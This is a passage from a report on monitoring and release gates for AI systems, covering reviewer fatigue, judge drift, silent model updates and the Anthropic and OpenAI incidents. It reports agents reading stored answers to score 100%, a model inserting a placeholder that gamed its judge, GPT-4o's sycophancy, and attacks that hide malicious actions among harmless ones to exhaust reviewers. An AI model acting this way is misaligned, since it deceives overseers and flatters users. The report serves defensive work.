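The same reasoning applies when deciding whether to use a stricter check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models that audit other work, half of it flawed. Giving them a detailed record of how the work was done cut their miss rate from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. Per 1,000 items, that means 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, so the record is worth including only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% of the work were flawed, a miss would have to be about 1,500 times as bad.

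A check can block more strictly if its design limits the harm from false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check on its coding agent's commands. A fast filter wrongly flags 8.5% of ordinary actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower model then reviews the flagged actions, which reduces false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second step lowers the expected harm unless a miss is more than about 780 times as harmful as a false alarm. The test had only 52 dangerous actions, so the miss rates are uncertain.

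Even with a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one false block, if errors are independent. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the refusal and looks for another approach, because stopping the session each time would make long tasks impractical. The software calls in the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

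### When to call a reviewer

Sending an alarm to a person costs R for the review and prevents harm only if the reviewer recognises the problem. If the chance of that is r, a review is worthwhile when

p × r × H > R, or p > R / (rH).

Suppose a review costs $5 and a harmful request costs $10,000. If reviewers recognise 80% of harmful requests, reviewing alarms is worthwhile when more than about 0.06% of them are right. The request rule's alarms are right 0.1% of the time, so they are worth reviewing. The reviews cost about $50,000 a day and prevent about $76,000 of harm. But the calculation assumes that reviewers stay attentive through thousands of false alarms.

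Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of this assumption. The company had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent, which asked for their permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It let through only six that testers had refused, so combining the check with human review would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

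Fatigue can explain only part of this result, because five out of six testers approved the command even early in a session. The testers were working in a test environment and had less to lose than people working on their own code. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with its own product. Still, with a recognition rate of 13.6%, the threshold in the earlier example rises to 0.37%. The same $50,000 of reviews would then prevent only about $13,000 of harm.

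High approval rates do not show that people have stopped paying attention. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but most of those requests are probably harmless, and the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Doctors and nurses similarly override some drug alerts more than 90% of the time, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may be justified. To measure attention, a team has to plant known problems among the alarms, as Anthropic did, and count how many its reviewers catch.

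Rarity also makes problems harder to notice. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people missed more targets as targets became rarer. In one experiment, they missed over half the targets when 10% of the images contained one. Adding reviewers does not help at that miss rate, because if each person independently misses 55% of targets, a majority vote of seven will miss 61%.

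Seeing a failure may make reviewers more attentive, but only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised agents whose work sometimes contained a defect with no visible sign. Right after a visible failure, they resolved 12 of 24 such defects. When one correct task came between the failure and the defect, they resolved 1 of 11. These samples are small, but a reviewer using the request rule would usually see far more than one harmless case between real failures, since there would be about 1,000 false alarms for every real one.

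### When alarms exceed the reviewers' capacity

A team that can review only 200 alarms a day has to set its threshold to produce about that many. If it picks 200 of the request rule's 10,010 alarms at random, it will find a harmful request about once every five days. A stricter rule with a false-positive rate of 0.002% would raise about 200 false alarms a day. Even if its sensitivity fell to 60%, it would flag six harmful requests a day, about 30 times as many as the random sample.

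Before release, the team can also hold a blocked file in a queue. This takes time but does not expose anyone to the file. An alarm about live use becomes less useful the longer the team takes to act on it, because the harm may continue.

The alarms that remain under a stricter threshold may also be harder to judge. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) studied people who check matches proposed by face-recognition software. At the strictest setting, the software made fewer false matches, but reviewers' detection rate for them was less than half that at looser settings. A team that changes its threshold should therefore measure its reviewers' detection rate again.

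Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. The reviewer checked actions proposed by a coding agent, most of them chosen to be difficult. When the system sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of the actions. This pattern follows from the assumed fatigue, and Turan did not test it on people.

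An attacker could exploit such fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, adding 50 harmless actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time. When the system sent 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions.

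## Finding out what changed when an alarm sounds

Even when an alarm is correct, the team still has to find out what caused it. If a refund agent's measured failure rate rises from 1% to 5%, the agent may have become worse, but the rise could also have other causes.

| What changed | Example | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Users | More customers ask about cancelled orders | Compare the mix of requests with the reference period |
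| Model version | A provider updates the model behind the same name | Test the hosted model for changes |
| Prompt | An engineer shortens the instructions | Compare hashes |
| Retrieval data, the documents the agent looks up | Someone rebuilds the document index | Compare hashes |
| Tools | The order system returns dates in a new format | Compare recent replies with logged ones |
| Serving software | An update changes how the software picks tokens | Compare versions and settings |
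| Automated judge | The judge starts to score more harshly | Re-score examples that people have already scored |

### Starting with the hashes

A sensible order puts the cheapest and most certain checks first.

1. Compare the hash of every artifact in service with the hash recorded at release.
2. Have the judge re-score examples with known human scores. Later steps may depend on the judge, so the team needs to know early whether it has changed.
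3. Test each hosted model for a change behind the same name.
4. Compare the serving settings and the replies from outside tools with the logs from the release.
5. Compare the current mix of requests with the reference period.

If the harm is serious, the team may have to return to the previous version before it finishes the diagnosis.

Comparing hashes takes seconds, but it helps most when the team keeps its artifacts fixed between releases. If every hash matches, the team's prompts, code, index and weights have not changed, so the team can look for the cause among users, outside services, serving software and the judge. If engineers edit the prompt every few days, each edit is another possible cause.

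A changed hash doesn't prove that the change caused the alarm. In March and April 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent complained that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, which was unaffected. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another had a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. The third added a prompt instruction to keep answers short.

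That instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the problem by removing individual lines from the prompt and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Many of its staff had also been using a different build from the public one, and Anthropic now wants more of them to use the exact public build.

### Why some changes cause no error message

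Ordinary software often stops with an error when two parts don't fit together. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) explains why AI systems often keep running instead.

A document index, for example, stores a list of numbers that an embedding model produces for each document. When a customer asks a question, the same model turns it into another list, and the software finds the documents whose lists are closest. If the team updates the embedding model without rebuilding the index, the new lists are no longer comparable with the stored ones. The search still returns documents as long as the lists have the same length, but those documents may be irrelevant, and the agent may then write a fluent answer based on the wrong policy.

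A hosted model can fail just as quietly. After an update, it still returns text, requests succeed and response times look normal. The team may have tuned its prompts, filters and alarm thresholds to the old model, which the provider may no longer offer. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) says that such changes take one day to several weeks to detect, and that monitoring error rates won't reveal them.

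Cesarano and Monperrus recommend attaching version identifiers to every response for the model, prompt, document index, safety filters and settings for choosing tokens. They say mainstream serving software does not yet log these identifiers for each response. They also propose an equivalent of a lockfile, the list of exact versions that software engineers use to rebuild a program. For an AI system, it would record which versions the team tested together and which ones depend on each other, such as an index and its embedding model.

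Suppose a team rebuilt its index, tightened a filter and edited its prompt within two weeks, and answers got worse. Dated logs would show which change came just before the decline. The logs would be even more useful if the team had first given the new prompt to a random half of customers, because it could then compare both prompts on the same day with the same mix of requests.

If all three changes reached everyone at once, the team can replay stored requests with one change reversed at a time. This may miss a fault that needs two changes together. Such faults do occur, as when Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short caused damage in combination with other prompt changes. Testing every combination of old and new versions would take eight configurations.

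### Checking the judge against frozen human scores

The judge model that scores a system's answers can change too. Li proposes a way to tell a worse system from a changed judge. Before monitoring begins, the team sets aside examples, called anchors, that people have already scored. The current judge re-scores them at intervals. Because the examples and human scores never change, a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge.

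In Li's main setup, a cheap judge scores every new item and a stronger judge scores about 30% of them. The main monitor looks for a fall in quality. After every fifth item, the stronger judge also re-scores one of 200 anchors, chosen at random. A second monitor uses an anytime-valid test to check whether the gap has moved up or down from its starting value.

A changed judge can set off both monitors, and the main one may react first. Li therefore adds a guard window of W items, during which the team waits before blaming the system:

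- **None:** neither monitor raises an alarm.
- **Judge:** the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the main monitor, or no more than W items after it.
- **System:** the main monitor raises an alarm, and the anchor monitor does not do so within the next W items.

Suppose the main alarm sounds at item 700 and the anchor alarm at item 800. The verdict is "system" with a 50-item window but "judge" with a 300-item window. A longer window prevents some wrong verdicts but delays correct ones. Waiting for 300 items takes 43 minutes at 10,000 items a day and three days at 100 a day.

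Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 items, with any change starting at item 300. One set of streams used answers from AI assistants and the other used summaries. The table gives results for the 200-anchor setup, with a window of 300 for the stricter prompt.

| What changed | Correct result, assistant answers | Correct result, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Judge silently updated to another model | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
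| Judge given a stricter scoring prompt | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| System became worse, judge unchanged | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Nothing | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

The 60 streams in the first row all contain the same judge update, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, so they don't show how well the method detects other updates. The new judge also gave higher scores on most measures. The main monitor reacts only to falling scores, so this update could hardly have caused a false "system" verdict, but it could hide a real decline. The new judge scored helpfulness 0.064 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and the monitor tolerates a fall of 0.05, so helpfulness could fall by about 0.11 before the judge's average score left the tolerated range.

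The stricter prompt is a harder test because it lowers scores, which can make a healthy system look worse. With a window of 50 items, Li's method wrongly blamed the system in 29 of 120 runs on assistant answers, compared with 10 when the window was 300. In half of the 120 runs, the system had also become worse, but Li still counted "judge" as the correct verdict.

The number of anchors matters a great deal. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring every 20 items, the method detected the silent update in only 4 of 60 streams. Li's rolling test used the same anchor scores and raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams. A carefully calibrated Page–Hinkley detector avoided most false alarms but detected the update in only 8% of assistant-answer streams.

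Li's main setup costs about 64% as much as having the stronger judge score every item, or 68% to 71% with the longer window. At Li's prices, full scoring of 10,000 items would cost $15.60, so the saving is only a few dollars a day. A version costing 21% as much missed most declines in the system. These figures exclude the cost of human scoring. A team could also re-score all 200 anchors whenever the main alarm sounds, for about 31 cents each time, but it would then miss a judge whose overly generous scores keep the alarm from sounding.

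When the judge has changed, the method can't show whether the system has also become worse, so after a "judge" verdict the team still has to check the system with a judge it trusts. A "system" verdict doesn't show whether the change came from users, prompts, models, documents or tools. The anchors also become outdated when the right answers change, such as after a new refund policy, and people must score them again. Li pools the anchors across topics, which makes it harder to detect a judge that has changed on only one topic.

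### Testing a hosted model for silent changes

A team can't hash weights that stay on a provider's servers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models online. All nine give some models dated or numbered names, but only two publish a list of which version each general name currently refers to. None lets outsiders verify that the model in service is the one described in its safety report. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in 19 months.

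Asking for a dated version is a simple precaution, but it doesn't hold everything around the model constant. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers can change safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address that customers use. The hosting company Replicate provides stronger identification by labeling each deployment with a hash of its contents, and it keeps older versions available.

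Without such a hash, the team can compare the model's current outputs with outputs saved at release. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a statistical comparison of two text samples. Newer tests need much less text.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the test compares their averages over several requests. It can detect a single step of further training, but only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, return these probabilities.

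*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only the model's text output. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the answer. At temperature zero, rounding differences make the answer alternate between the two. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, so that the same token appears every time. The test uses five such prompts, with 50 saved answers to each and three new answers per check. The researchers found border inputs for 73% to 78% of 131 services. A service with perfectly repeatable outputs would have none, but a team could simply compare its old and new outputs.

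The table shows how often each test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where guessing would give 50%. Costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Test | Changed model scored higher | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | 90% | $2.20 |
| 100 algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| Model equality testing, original settings | 67% | $146 |
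| Model equality testing, temperature zero | 88% | $67 |

The second and last rows come from a later experiment with more models, so small differences between rows mean little. These percentages are not false-alarm rates, which depend on the threshold. Hourly checks with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 88 false alarms a year on an unchanged model.

In live use, both teams therefore set much stricter rules. The probability test required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level. It found 37 suspected changes among 189 services over more than four months, but no provider confirmed any of them. The border-input test required a change to last at least four days, and it found eight such changes among 53 services in 23 days. One provider's public record confirmed that it had replaced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different 14-billion-parameter one.

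These tests also react to harmless changes in hardware or software. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) checks whether the provider has substituted another model by asking for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100. Models differ in which answers they give most often, so the answers form a fingerprint. With about 120 questions, the test wrongly rejected 10.6% of genuine models and wrongly accepted the same share of substitutes. With the full set of questions, both rates fell to 7.3%, and collecting the answers cost about $0.21 per model.

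Bruckner measured the error for genuine models by comparing two halves of the same set of answers. When different providers offered the same model, 10 of 34 pairs differed by more than the test would normally allow. A team should therefore collect its reference answers from the provider it uses.

Changes that affect only some requests are harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test from *Model Equality Testing* did no better than chance when the model was replaced on 20% of requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses random numbers and strings to look for such mixtures. Its test detected a 30% share of substituted answers 85% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. These figures cover only pairs of models whose answers differed enough for the test to work.

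### Anthropic's three serving faults

In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models reported worse answers, including Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English questions and obvious syntax errors in code. Other users noticed nothing wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problems to three faults in the systems that serve the models.

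The first fault began on August 5 and sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none.

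The other two faults followed on August 25 and 26. A wrong setting occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, which produced the foreign characters. A rewrite of the code that picks tokens then exposed a bug in a compiler, which translates code for the chips. The bug could make the software drop the most probable token, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug, but the engineers removed that workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause.

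Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, and tried changes on small groups first. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, the team did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

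Persistent complaints led Anthropic to start investigating in late August, and users' specific examples helped engineers isolate the faults. The compiler bug was especially hard to trace because it could disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools. They eventually reproduced it in a small piece of code that gave correct results on an ordinary processor. Anthropic corrected the routing and reversed the other two changes between September 2 and 12, although the routing fix took longer to reach some outside platforms.

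The small tests for hosted models could easily have missed the first fault. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server independently, 15 test requests have an 11% chance of reaching it at least once. If 16% do, the chance is 93%. Because related requests tended to stay on one server, a tester might have had an even smaller chance of reaching it.

Logging the server group with each request could have made the fault much easier to find. If 1% of answers fail on the right servers and 20% fail on the wrong ones, misdirecting 0.8% of requests raises the overall failure rate only from 1% to 1.15%. A single test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection would need about 28,000 labelled answers to detect that rise, but about 14 to detect the rise to 20% if all the answers came from the wrong servers.

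Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems customers use. It added a test for unexpected characters before each deployment and planned to build better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It also replaced the approximate method of finding likely tokens with an exact one, even though the exact method is slightly less efficient.

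## Combining scans, tests and monitoring in a release decision

Anthropic's evaluations missed faults that its users noticed, even though the company also tried changes on small groups first. A team approving a release must decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence, and what to do when two kinds conflict. Some engineers want a release gate that always gives the same answer for the same files, so that other people can audit and enforce it. Other engineers regard any single verdict before release as weak evidence about a system whose behaviour varies.

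### Two views of the release gate

Martin Fowler of Thoughtworks made the classic case for repeatable tests in *Eradicating Non-Determinism in Tests* (2011). If a test sometimes fails when the code has no bug, engineers can't tell which failures matter, so they learn to ignore them. With ten such tests in a suite of 100, they soon ignore failures in the other 90 too. Fowler advises moving unreliable tests to a separate suite and limiting its size, for instance to eight tests, so that they are fixed quickly. His advice concerns regression tests, and he accepts that randomised tests help to find unusual cases and that performance measurements always vary.

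*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) extends the argument to AI systems that improve themselves. In one of Wahi's systems, a language model rewrote the instructions of a judge model that rated code, and the software kept whichever version produced ratings closest to a set of reference ratings. In an early prototype, the model replaced the instructions with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, so the software recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. Because this lowered the average error from 0.96 to 0.92 points, the system adopted the placeholder. Fixed rules now check every change first, and no language model can approve a change that they reject. A language model still judges questions that the rules can't settle, such as whether a new instruction teaches something general or just repeats a test case.

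Fixed rules also let outsiders check a verdict, since anyone can rerun them. *Bounded Loops* (2026) contrasts this with using a language model as a gate, where the error rate would be "a property of that model on that day". The paper therefore turns requirements that seem to need judgment into rules. For example, it counts a written objective as measurable if it has a number, a unit and a deadline in date format.

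A rule like this is easy to satisfy without serving its purpose, since "sell 0 umbrellas by 2030-01-01" would pass. A fixed rule can also give the same wrong verdict every time. The one that adopted Wahi's placeholder compared two error figures and kept the lower one, and it would do the same on every rerun.

Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), also from Thoughtworks, argue the other side in *AI Assurance*. They consider one passing run weak evidence and consistently high scores over several weeks strong evidence, because outputs vary and a provider can update a model without telling its customers. *GardenBench* (2026), a small benchmark that tests models daily, may have detected such an update. In a July 2026 trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dropped slightly from one day to the next, and two days later OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The drop could also be due to chance.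 According to the OECD's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, prepared by more than 100 experts, similarly found that evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance.

Random variation is the easier part of this problem because running more tests reduces it. Repeating the same tests every week would show whether the system had changed but reveal little about requests the suite leaves out. A single verdict is weak mainly because the tests cover only some inputs and the system or its users may change afterwards. Neither reason applies to checking a file for pickle instructions, where the verdict holds as long as the file's hash stays the same. Badagi and colleagues themselves keep a layer of deterministic checks beneath their statistical ones.

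Auditors don't always need a gate that would give the same verdict if run again. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), which describes a system of fixed rules for business agents, distinguishes two kinds of audit. Re-execution runs the current check again on frozen inputs. Historical replay reconstructs the original decision under the rules that applied at the time. A statistical gate can support historical replay if the team stores every answer, score and threshold, because an auditor can recompute the verdict from them. The auditor would have to draw a new sample to find out whether the stored answers were typical, and the new verdict would occasionally differ from the original, at the error rates the team chose for the gate.

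### A procedure that uses both

A team can therefore use fixed rules for narrow properties and statistical tests for behaviour, in this order:

1. Block the release if a scan finds a defect that it can settle with certainty.
2. Test behaviour against pass marks, with the number of runs and the error rates fixed beforehand.
3. Run the new version in shadow. It receives copies of live requests, but customers see only the old version's answers.
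4. Start a canary release, which gives the new version a small share of real traffic, with the test and the stopping rule fixed in advance.
5. Widen the release in stages. Each monitor has a named owner, who may return to the old version without asking anyone when the monitor reaches its trigger.
6. Turn every incident into a permanent test.

A changed hash, a pickle file where the policy allows only Safetensors, and a refund tool without an upper limit are good reasons for a hard block, because a program can establish each one exactly. A scan can also check that the agent will produce the records that later monitoring needs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose email tool writes no structured log and whose customer database query has no approval step. Both gaps would make it harder to find out afterwards what the agent had done, though neither proves that it will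 do harm.

Checks that address broader questions, such as whether an agent has more permissions than it needs, make poor hard blocks. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well scanners found unneeded permissions in 1,187 agent configurations. It scored them by F1, which combines sensitivity and precision in one number between 0 and 1. Flagging every permission scored 0.601, the combined rule-based scanner 0.654, and a language model 0.695. The rule-based scanner found 91% of the excess permissions, but that figure and its F1 score imply that only about 51% of its flags were right, compared with 43% for flagging everything. In one of the six data sources, a rule that looked only at the order of the listed permissions made no errors, because the needed permission always came first. Such a result reflects how the data was assembled and would not carry over to a team's own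 agents.

A scan can also miss too much to serve as the main defence. In *AgentTrap* (2026), which tests malicious add-on packages for agents, the best scanner from outside the project flagged 50 of 91 malicious tasks. A team can still block what such a scanner finds if the cost rule supports blocking, but it should not treat the packages that the scanner doesn't flag as safe.

**Pass marks.** A sequential test like Wald's can shorten this step. The team should also plant a few cases that an honest system can't pass, such as questions with a deliberately wrong stored answer, so that a perfect score is a sign of cheating. In one of Wahi's systems, agents found the stored answers and scored 100%, although their true pass rate was 68%.

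*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow running because it can measure accuracy and safety without putting patients at risk. For an agent, shadow running has two gaps. The team has to block or simulate the new version's actions, since otherwise a customer might receive two refunds. The customer also responds to the old version's messages, so the new version never has to handle replies to its own.

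During the **canary**, real customers see the new version's answers. The framework recommends setting stopping criteria beforehand and suggests tracking error rates, task completion time, user satisfaction, and incidents or near misses. The team should assign customers to the old and new versions at random and compare them over the same days. If the old version fails in 1% of conversations, and the team wants a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 2% with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it needs about 2,500 labelled conversations from each version. At 100 labels a day per version, that takes 25 days, so the canary's length may depend on how fast the team can label conversations. If the team wants to check the results every day, it should use a statistical test designed for repeated looks.

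Maiorano turned failures from held and rejected builds into new tests, and added cases from internal use and hostile prompts. Over four weeks, the main suite grew from 59 to 133 scenarios, and success rates tended to fall as it became harder. A team should therefore run both the old and new versions on the enlarged suite before comparing them. It should also leave tests based on past failures out of its estimate of the failure rate, because they are not a random sample of real use.

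Maiorano's gate rejected two builds, both because they cited sources in only half of the answers that required them. Without the citation threshold, one of the gate's five thresholds, both builds would have passed, so the gate caught the defect only because someone had thought to check for it. The gate ran in a staging environment, and its results don't show how well the builds it passed would have served outside customers.

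### Who may waive a block

Sooner or later, a team will want to release a version that the gate has blocked. In *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, Catapang (2026) proposes that every gate have a measurable trigger, a route for escalating disputes and a record for auditors. The proposal includes an evaluation plan but has no results yet. In Wahi's software, no component can both propose a change and apply it. By the same principle, nobody should waive a block on a release they are responsible for delivering.

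A possible set of rules for the refund agent looks like this:

| What blocked the release | Who may waive it | What could justify a waiver |
|---|---|---|
| A hash differs from the recorded one | Nobody | Nothing; the team rebuilds from the recorded files |
| A scanner flagged a file | Head of security | A review of that exact file |
| A behavioural test failed | The executive who answers for the harm, after written advice from a safety reviewer | A restriction that removes the risk, such as sending refunds above $50 to staff |
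| A behavioural test was inconclusive | Nobody | Nothing; the team collects more runs under the original plan |
| The canary reached its stopping rule | Nobody | Nothing; the team fixes the fault and starts a new canary |

For each waiver, the team records the file hashes, the rule and its version, the result, the reason, and any restriction that replaces the block. It also records who asked for the waiver, who approved it and when it expires.

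Rerunning a failed test until it passes amounts to an unrecorded waiver. In the earlier example of Wald's test, a version that succeeds only 90% of the time has a 10% chance of passing on one attempt and a 27% chance of passing at least once in three. The log should therefore include every attempt, and the team should resubmit a failed version only after changing something.

### Adding up tests and canary traffic

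The service in the earlier example receives 10 million requests a day, and its team ran 10,000 behavioural tests without a failure. The team has now given the new version 1% of traffic for a day. The monitor and the staff who review its alarms found no failures among those 100,000 requests.

The team has to reduce both numbers before using them in the 3/n formula. The tests resemble real use imperfectly, so the team counts them as only 1,000, which assumes that failures are at most ten times as common in real use as in the tests. The canary traffic is real, but the monitor misses some failures. If it flags 62.5% of them and reviewers recognise 80% of the flagged failures, the combined sensitivity is 50%, so 100,000 requests count as 50,000.

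With n tests, a discount factor d, m canary requests and sensitivity s, the chance of finding no failures at a true failure rate p is about e^(−p(n/d + sm)). Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

U = 3 / (n/d + sm).

The tests alone give a limit of 3 failures in 1,000 requests. After the day of canary traffic, the limit is 3 in 51,000, or about 6 in 100,000. Lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million effective requests, or 60 such days, without a failure.

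| What 10,000 tests count as | Monitor's sensitivity | Upper limit after one day, per 100,000 | Clean canary days needed for one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 5.9 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 5.0 | 60 |
| 0 | 50% | 6.0 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 3.0 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 27 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 150 | about 3,000 |

The result depends almost entirely on the monitor's sensitivity. Ignoring the tests raises the limit only from 5.9 to 6.0, while lowering the sensitivity from 50% to 10% raises it to 27. The tests contribute as much as the canary only if the sensitivity is as low as 1%.

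The discount matters more when the team is deciding whether to start the canary, because it then has only the test results. If the error were a factor of 21, as in the worst of the replays by Williams and colleagues, 10,000 tests would count as only 476, and the limit before the canary would rise from 3 to 6.3 in 1,000. Handwritten tests could be further from real use than those replays.

The 50% sensitivity figure also needs evidence, which a team can get by planting known failures in the canary traffic. If its monitor and reviewers catch 10 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 27% to 73%. At 27%, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 11 in 100,000 instead of 6. Twenty planted failures are therefore enough to show that the monitor and reviewers can detect failures, but too few to estimate the limit precisely.

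Sixty days is a long time to wait, and the team doesn't have to stay at 1%. If each day ends without a known failure, it can increase the share:

| Day | Share of traffic | Upper limit at the start of the day | Failures that day at this limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3 in 1,000 | 300 |
| 2 | 10% | 59 in a million | 59 |
| 3 | 100% | 5.4 in a million | 54 |

At the same initial limit of 3 failures in 1,000, releasing to everyone on the first day could have caused 30,000 failures. The canary would also have revealed a rate that high quickly, because a monitor with 50% sensitivity would find one failure every 667 requests on average, or about every ten minutes at 1% of traffic. Running the new version in shadow for a day beforehand could give as much evidence as the canary's first day without exposing any customers, if the monitor worked equally well on answers that no customer had seen.

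The calculation gives a limit below one in a million by the end of the third day, but only if reviewers can keep up with the alarms. Suppose the monitor also flags 0.1% of sound requests, raising about 100 false alarms on the first day, 1,000 on the second and 10,000 on the third. If staff can review 200 randomly chosen alarms a day, they see a fifth of them on the second day and 2% on the third. Those two days, and every later day at full traffic, then add only 100,000 effective requests each. Reaching one in a million would take about a month instead of three days, and far more customers would be exposed in the meantime.

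An average sensitivity can also be misleading. If the monitor detects every wrong refund amount but no advice that harms a customer, its average might be 50%, but the canary provides no evidence about harmful advice. The limit for that failure is still 3 in 1,000, or higher if the tests missed it too.

### OpenAI's sycophancy release

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update like this to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The model became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's longer account, explains how the update passed its checks.

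The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI used automated evaluations, safety tests, hands-on trials by experienced staff, and an A/B test, which gave the update to a small number of customers and compared their reactions with those of others. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the customers in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy, and it had not asked the testers to look for it. The company had to choose between the favourable test results and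 the testers' vague warning, and it released the update on the basis of the results.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours to do while keeping the service stable. The faulty version had served at least some customers for roughly four or five days. A team that plans to roll back within minutes should rehearse it, because rolling back a large service takes time.

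A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the test measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, and people may well prefer a model that agrees with them. In the worked case's terms, the test's sensitivity to this failure was close to zero, so more traffic would only have made the company more confident in the wrong answer. Similar ratings had also served as a reward in training. Wahi's placeholder succeeded for a related reason. The optimiser improved the same figure that the gate checked.

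OpenAI changed its launch rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and flaws in its personality, can now block a launch as safety risks do. This applies even when the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of a problem is an indirect measure or a tester's judgment. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on trials, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates.

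Letting a tester's judgment block a launch conflicts with requiring a gate that always produces the same result, since another tester might judge differently. A team can still make such a block auditable by having the tester save the conversations behind it and having others score them without knowing which version wrote them. It is also unclear how often these warnings are right, because OpenAI describes one that was but doesn't say how many launches went well after testers had expressed similar doubts. With so many users, though, a few days' delay could be worthwhile even if most warnings were false alarms.

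### What the law requires before and after release

Some laws also require both checks before release and monitoring afterwards. The European Union's AI Act does so for high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools and some medical AI. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. The provider does this assessment itself for many uses, but an independent body must do it for some.

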